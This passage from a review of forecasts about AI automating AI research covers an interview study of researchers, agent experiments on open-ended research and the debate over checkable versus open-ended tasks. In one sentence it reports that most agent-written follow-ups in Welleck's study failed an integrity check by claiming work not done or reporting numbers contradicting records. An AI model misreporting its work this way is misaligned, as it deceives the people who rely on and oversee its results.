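Field and colleagues looked at the difference more closely in their interview study. They invited 182 researchers and spoke for 40 to 60 minutes with each of the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and four had left such a company. Nine were at universities, including five PhD students. The other five came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits.

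Company and university researchers described much the same route to automated research. Seventeen interviewees expected AI to become very good at programming, then to take over parts of research projects, and finally to run whole projects. They disagreed about the obstacles. Most of the company researchers thought that steady improvements would be enough. University researchers were more divided, and several saw obstacles that only new concepts would overcome. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes the field, partly because even experts can rarely recognise such an idea in advance. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student.

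The interviewees had their own explanations. Company researchers said that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. A former company researcher said that employees remembered what AI had been like two and four years earlier, and that the arguments people made then had "just turned out to be false". The subject was risky at universities. One PhD student said that people who raised it might be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described the prevailing attitude as "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate.

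Some company researchers also said that strong believers tend to leave universities for the companies. This makes it very hard to tell whether company researchers expect rapid progress because of what they see at work or because people who already expected it chose to work there. The four former employees held mixed views, perhaps because doubters leave, or because people become less certain once they no longer see the latest models. To find out, a study would have to question the same people before and after they changed jobs.

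At least one company researcher also underestimated progress. This person assumed that METR's time horizon, at a 50% success rate, would keep doubling every four months and reach 40 hours after about five more doublings, in spring 2027. On that schedule, it should have been around three hours in early 2026. METR measured about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was above five.

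The sample limits what the study can establish. Field and colleagues found seven interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and contacts from a training programme for AI safety researchers, so most interviewees had probably thought about the subject more than their own colleagues had. The company researchers were also further along in their careers than most of the academics, so seniority may explain some of the difference between the groups. One author devised the categories alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted people's positions for the charts. The interviewers didn't ask a standard question about when AGI would arrive, so the results don't show how many years apart the groups' forecasts are.

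They also heard that people in China were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, and that Chinese companies cared more about making money from applications. These reports are hard to reconcile with Grace's 2016 survey, in which researchers who had studied in China expected HLMI 48 years earlier than those who had studied in the United States. But there is very little interview evidence on China, and someone can expect HLMI early without expecting an intelligence explosion.

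### Checkable and open-ended research

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take a different view from the AI Futures Project, which published its forecast for 2027 on the same day, 10 November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program pass its tests, and on open-ended tasks, such as deciding which hypothesis deserves a month's work. Because most tests of automated research use checkable tasks, they think these tests provide little evidence about whether AI can take over research as a whole.

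Their main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Kirgis and Kapoor's team gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

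The agents did all the programming without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions close to the authors' own but abandoned them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half the model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents mostly added caveats. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

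Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew AI agents had done the work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also acknowledges that the team is known for its position in this debate, and that its members disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had got stuck on their early conclusions.

Other groups got similar results, though. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) had nine agents write 135 follow-ups to scientific papers. None met all the conditions set by scientists at US national laboratories, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or reported numbers that contradicted the records. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could discover a training technique as good as one in a human paper that the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved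 15% of that technique's gains.

These results show a gap in 2026, but one round of tests can't show that the gap is growing. Better evidence for that comes from Ryan Greenblatt, who has short timelines. In spring 2026 he estimated, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, that AI had an even chance of completing programming tasks that take a person a month to several years, if the results were easy to check and the task needed few new ideas. Those tasks were about 20 times as long as the ones AI could manage among METR's tasks, and he had expected them to be only about four times as long. He also thought that AI's judgement was improving much more slowly than its general ability to act on its own.

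Greenblatt nevertheless raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He argued that a lot of AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, so AIs that worked as very fast engineers with mediocre judgement would speed it up considerably, even if people still had to supply the ideas. The faster progress would then lead to AIs with better judgement sooner.

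Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that gains on checkable work will lead to explosive progress, because the slowest part of a process limits the whole. If AI makes half of the work 100 times as fast and the other half takes as long as before, the whole process becomes slightly less than twice as fast. They admit they don't know whether AI progress requires open-ended research.

Lifland and colleagues expect AI to close the gap because they think research taste, or judgement about experiments, improves along with other abilities. In those of their simulated futures that match METR's estimate, AI's research taste had typically reached the level of a median researcher by September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the two agent-written papers that experts rejected outright that summer. But the agents used public models, while METR had seen data on unreleased ones. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat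 the experiment with newer models, which should help settle the matter.

Slow progress on judgement might also be easy to miss. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a test in which 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, tried to reproduce a 2018 experiment. Almost every attempt failed until GPT-5. But models had been meeting more of the test's 14 requirements since GPT-3.5, so someone who looked only at success or failure would have seen no progress for years and then a sudden breakthrough. Research judgement could be improving similarly. The example can't establish this, because a past experiment has a known right answer and new research doesn't.

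OpenAI's figures suggest that agents' success depends on more than whether the work is checkable or open-ended. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, the software that runs trained models. Writing inference code is programming, which should be among the easier kinds of work to check.

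In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan also argued that AI can often learn to handle unusual cases only by doing real tasks inside real organisations, which takes time. Daniel Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to remove most of AI's need for such experience. If Narayanan is right, a SAR could arrive in 2027 and AI might still need many years to learn jobs outside research.
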